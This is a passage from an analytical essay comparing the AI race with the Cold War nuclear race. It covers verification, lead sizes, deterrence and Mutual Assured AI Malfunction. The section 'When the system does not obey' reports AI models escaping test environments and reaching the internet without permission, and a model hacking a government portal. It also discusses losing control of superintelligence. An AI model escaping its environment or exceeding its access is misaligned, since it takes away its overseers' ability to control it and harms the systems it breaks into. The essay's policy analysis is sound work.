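The Americans could recognise a Soviet nuclear test from its fallout, but they had great trouble finding missile bases. With AI, it is easier to find the big installations than to learn what developers have achieved in them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites can detect large data centres. But a satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, and successful training produces nothing like fallout for other countries to detect.

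An AI developer might therefore keep a lead secret for months, which was hardly possible with tested hydrogen bombs. Outsiders can test released models, but the leading American companies have said since April 2026 that they are holding back some research models as too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and methods for spreading training over many sites will eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres, which may make their work harder to detect.

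The most optimistic answer in Hatz's review comes from Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments checked compliance with nuclear treaties. He thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods beforehand. The history of satellites gives him some support, since the Americans had no good way to search for Soviet missile bases in 1957 but had one by September 1961. However, they did not have to invent it while the missiles were changing every few months.

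### When AI speeds up AI research

Physicists learned from each hydrogen bomb test, and their computers improved, but the physicists still had to design the next bomb themselves. AI systems can already help with the programming and experiments that produce their successors. If they come to do most of that work, a short lag could matter much more than it did in the 1950s.

If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a developer who is *t* months behind is where the leader was *t* months ago. The leader has since doubled its capability *t*/*d* times, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*).

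Four months is close to the current lag of open models, which a Mozilla report cited in Mint's *America versus China* puts at 4.4 months. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lag makes the leader twice as capable (2^(4/4)). If it doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader sixteen times as capable (2^(4/1)).

| Lag (*t*) | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
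|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The gap could also widen before the follower had a chance to respond. Suppose a developer's capability doubles every four months until it reaches a certain level, and every month after that. When the leader reaches that level, a follower four months behind is half as capable. The follower gets there four months later, but by then the leader has doubled its capability four more times and is sixteen times as capable as the follower. If the follower then stole the leader's model, the advantage would disappear at once.

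York thought a five-month Soviet lead in staged hydrogen bombs would have mattered little. If AI capability doubled every month, a five-month lead would make the leader's AI 32 times as capable as its rival's, so his conclusion might not apply.

The formula holds only if the leader keeps up its pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument that extra chips and data bring smaller and smaller gains, which would make it easier to catch up than to pull ahead. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, a four-month lag would leave the follower behind by a factor of only 1.4. They add that AI systems might find better algorithms fast enough to offset the shrinking gains, but leave the question open.

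A model that is sixteen times as capable on some measure does not give its owner sixteen times the military power. The measure might be the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, and no one knows how to convert that into ships or missiles. The Hindustan Times column gives the example of a jet engine schematic that OpenAI's Astra model drew for a user. To produce the engine, somebody would still have to design tools, build a factory and train its workers, and the model might get stuck at every stage.

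Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics matter too. Suppose a new weapon needs 24 months of research and 36 months to build in quantity and hand over to trained crews. Making the research sixteen times as fast would cut it to six weeks, but the whole programme would still take more than three years, down from five. The history of the R-7 fits this example, but hacking does not, because a new hacking tool needs no factory.

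### Whether the loser could still deter

Once both sides had missiles in silos and submarines, a country could fall behind in the nuclear race and still retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage in AI might take that ability away.

Aschenbrenner expects such an advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories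 might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

His own numbers support a long lead better than a short one. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress a year, so a lead of two or three years would be worth twenty to thirty years of ordinary progress, matching the coalition's advantage in the Gulf. A four-month lead would be worth only a little over three years. For it to be worth twenty, military research would have to run at sixty times its normal speed.

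Aschenbrenner separately argues that even a short lead could matter. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their successors faster and faster, so a few months might separate human-level AI from AI far above that level. He thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had built new weapons. This requires very fast doubling and an enemy whose nuclear forces depend on computers that a hacker can reach.

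Destroying a nuclear deterrent also requires near-perfect success. Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through. Kennedy held back in 1962 when he thought an air strike on Cuba might leave about that many missiles intact. A government with superintelligence might do much better than 99%, but it would have to risk its cities on an untested plan.

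Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a threshold level of AI that would let its owner dominate everybody below it, including a rival only one step behind. People who want to race often assume there is one. Progress may be smoother, so that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country would then need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and they could prevent such a lead by theft or sabotage.

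A game can represent the choice between racing and holding back. Each number in it is the value of an outcome to one country, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after their changes | 3 | 1 |

Supporters hold that a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, and to racing alone, because the winner may not gain dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But under their revised values, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. They argue that racing would convince the rival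 that it must race too, and that a country that holds back can still use agreements or threats to restrain its rival.

### When the system does not obey

Bombs could explode by accident and radars could give false alarms, but a bomb could not pursue a goal of its own, whereas an advanced AI system might. According to Minval Politika's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that models got out of their test environments and reached the internet without permission. Homeland Security News Wire reports that an OpenAI model hacked into the Australian government's Medicare portal, an incident that became public in September 2026. None of these incidents has caused large-scale damage so far.

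Cold War strategists assumed that whoever built a weapon would control it, so the winner of a race would benefit from winning. That assumption is weaker for AI. Bauschard asks why Americans should expect to remain in charge of an AI powerful enough to make industry and alliances irrelevant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that an intelligence explosion is the most plausible route to a decisive advantage, but also makes it more likely that no human group will hold that advantage.

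The risk of losing control also gives a lead a use it did not have in the 1950s. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to pause for about six months at a critical point and check that its systems are safe. He says a two-month lead would leave no margin. The current American lead is four to eight months, so such a pause would use up most or all of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country can get that lead only by moving faster, which leaves safety researchers less time. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. More capable systems might help them work faster, but some of the necessary work is political, and new laws and international agreements take time even if the technology improves.

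A defender of the nuclear analogy can answer that neither superpower wanted the other to have an accident. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex safety technology is hard to share without considerable trust, because explaining it can reveal secrets. AI rivals would face the same difficulty, but a common fear of losing control would give them a reason to try sharing it anyway.

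### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to keep rivals from seeking dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. They argue that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first, and if every government expected this, none would try to build one.

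A state could begin by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. To keep this from turning into a war, the three suggest that governments make the steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They deny that they are calling for attacks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford finds it unclear whether they are predicting this arrangement or recommending it.

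Wildeford and a colleague doubt the prediction. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it. AI has no clear line that a developer must not cross, and a government might not know who had sabotaged its training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* agrees that rivals could not monitor such lines and doubts that sabotage would stop a project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) focuses on the need to know how close a rival is to superintelligence, which he thinks is harder than the proposal suggests.

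A government that cannot see its rival's progress may overestimate it, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles. Under MAIM, that mistake could lead directly to an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it. They also worry that developers will defend so well against hackers and saboteurs that rivals can threaten them only with missiles. They do not reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race might be just as likely to end in nuclear war, and a few years' delay could give researchers time to make AI safer.

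In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by restating why they think sabotage is likely in any case. They argue that if capable states will threaten projects that endanger their survival, rules that all sides understand are better than improvisation. This is a good reason to discuss the rules, but it does not show that states would follow them, since governments also have to agree on what they are seeing.

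MAIM also reverses the Cold War advice to protect weapons from attack. A government whose data centres were safe from sabotage would be harder to deter, so MAIM works only if each side leaves its most valuable projects exposed. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. But by then each could count the other's launchers and had hundreds of missiles at sea, so a little cheating could not have stopped either side from retaliating.
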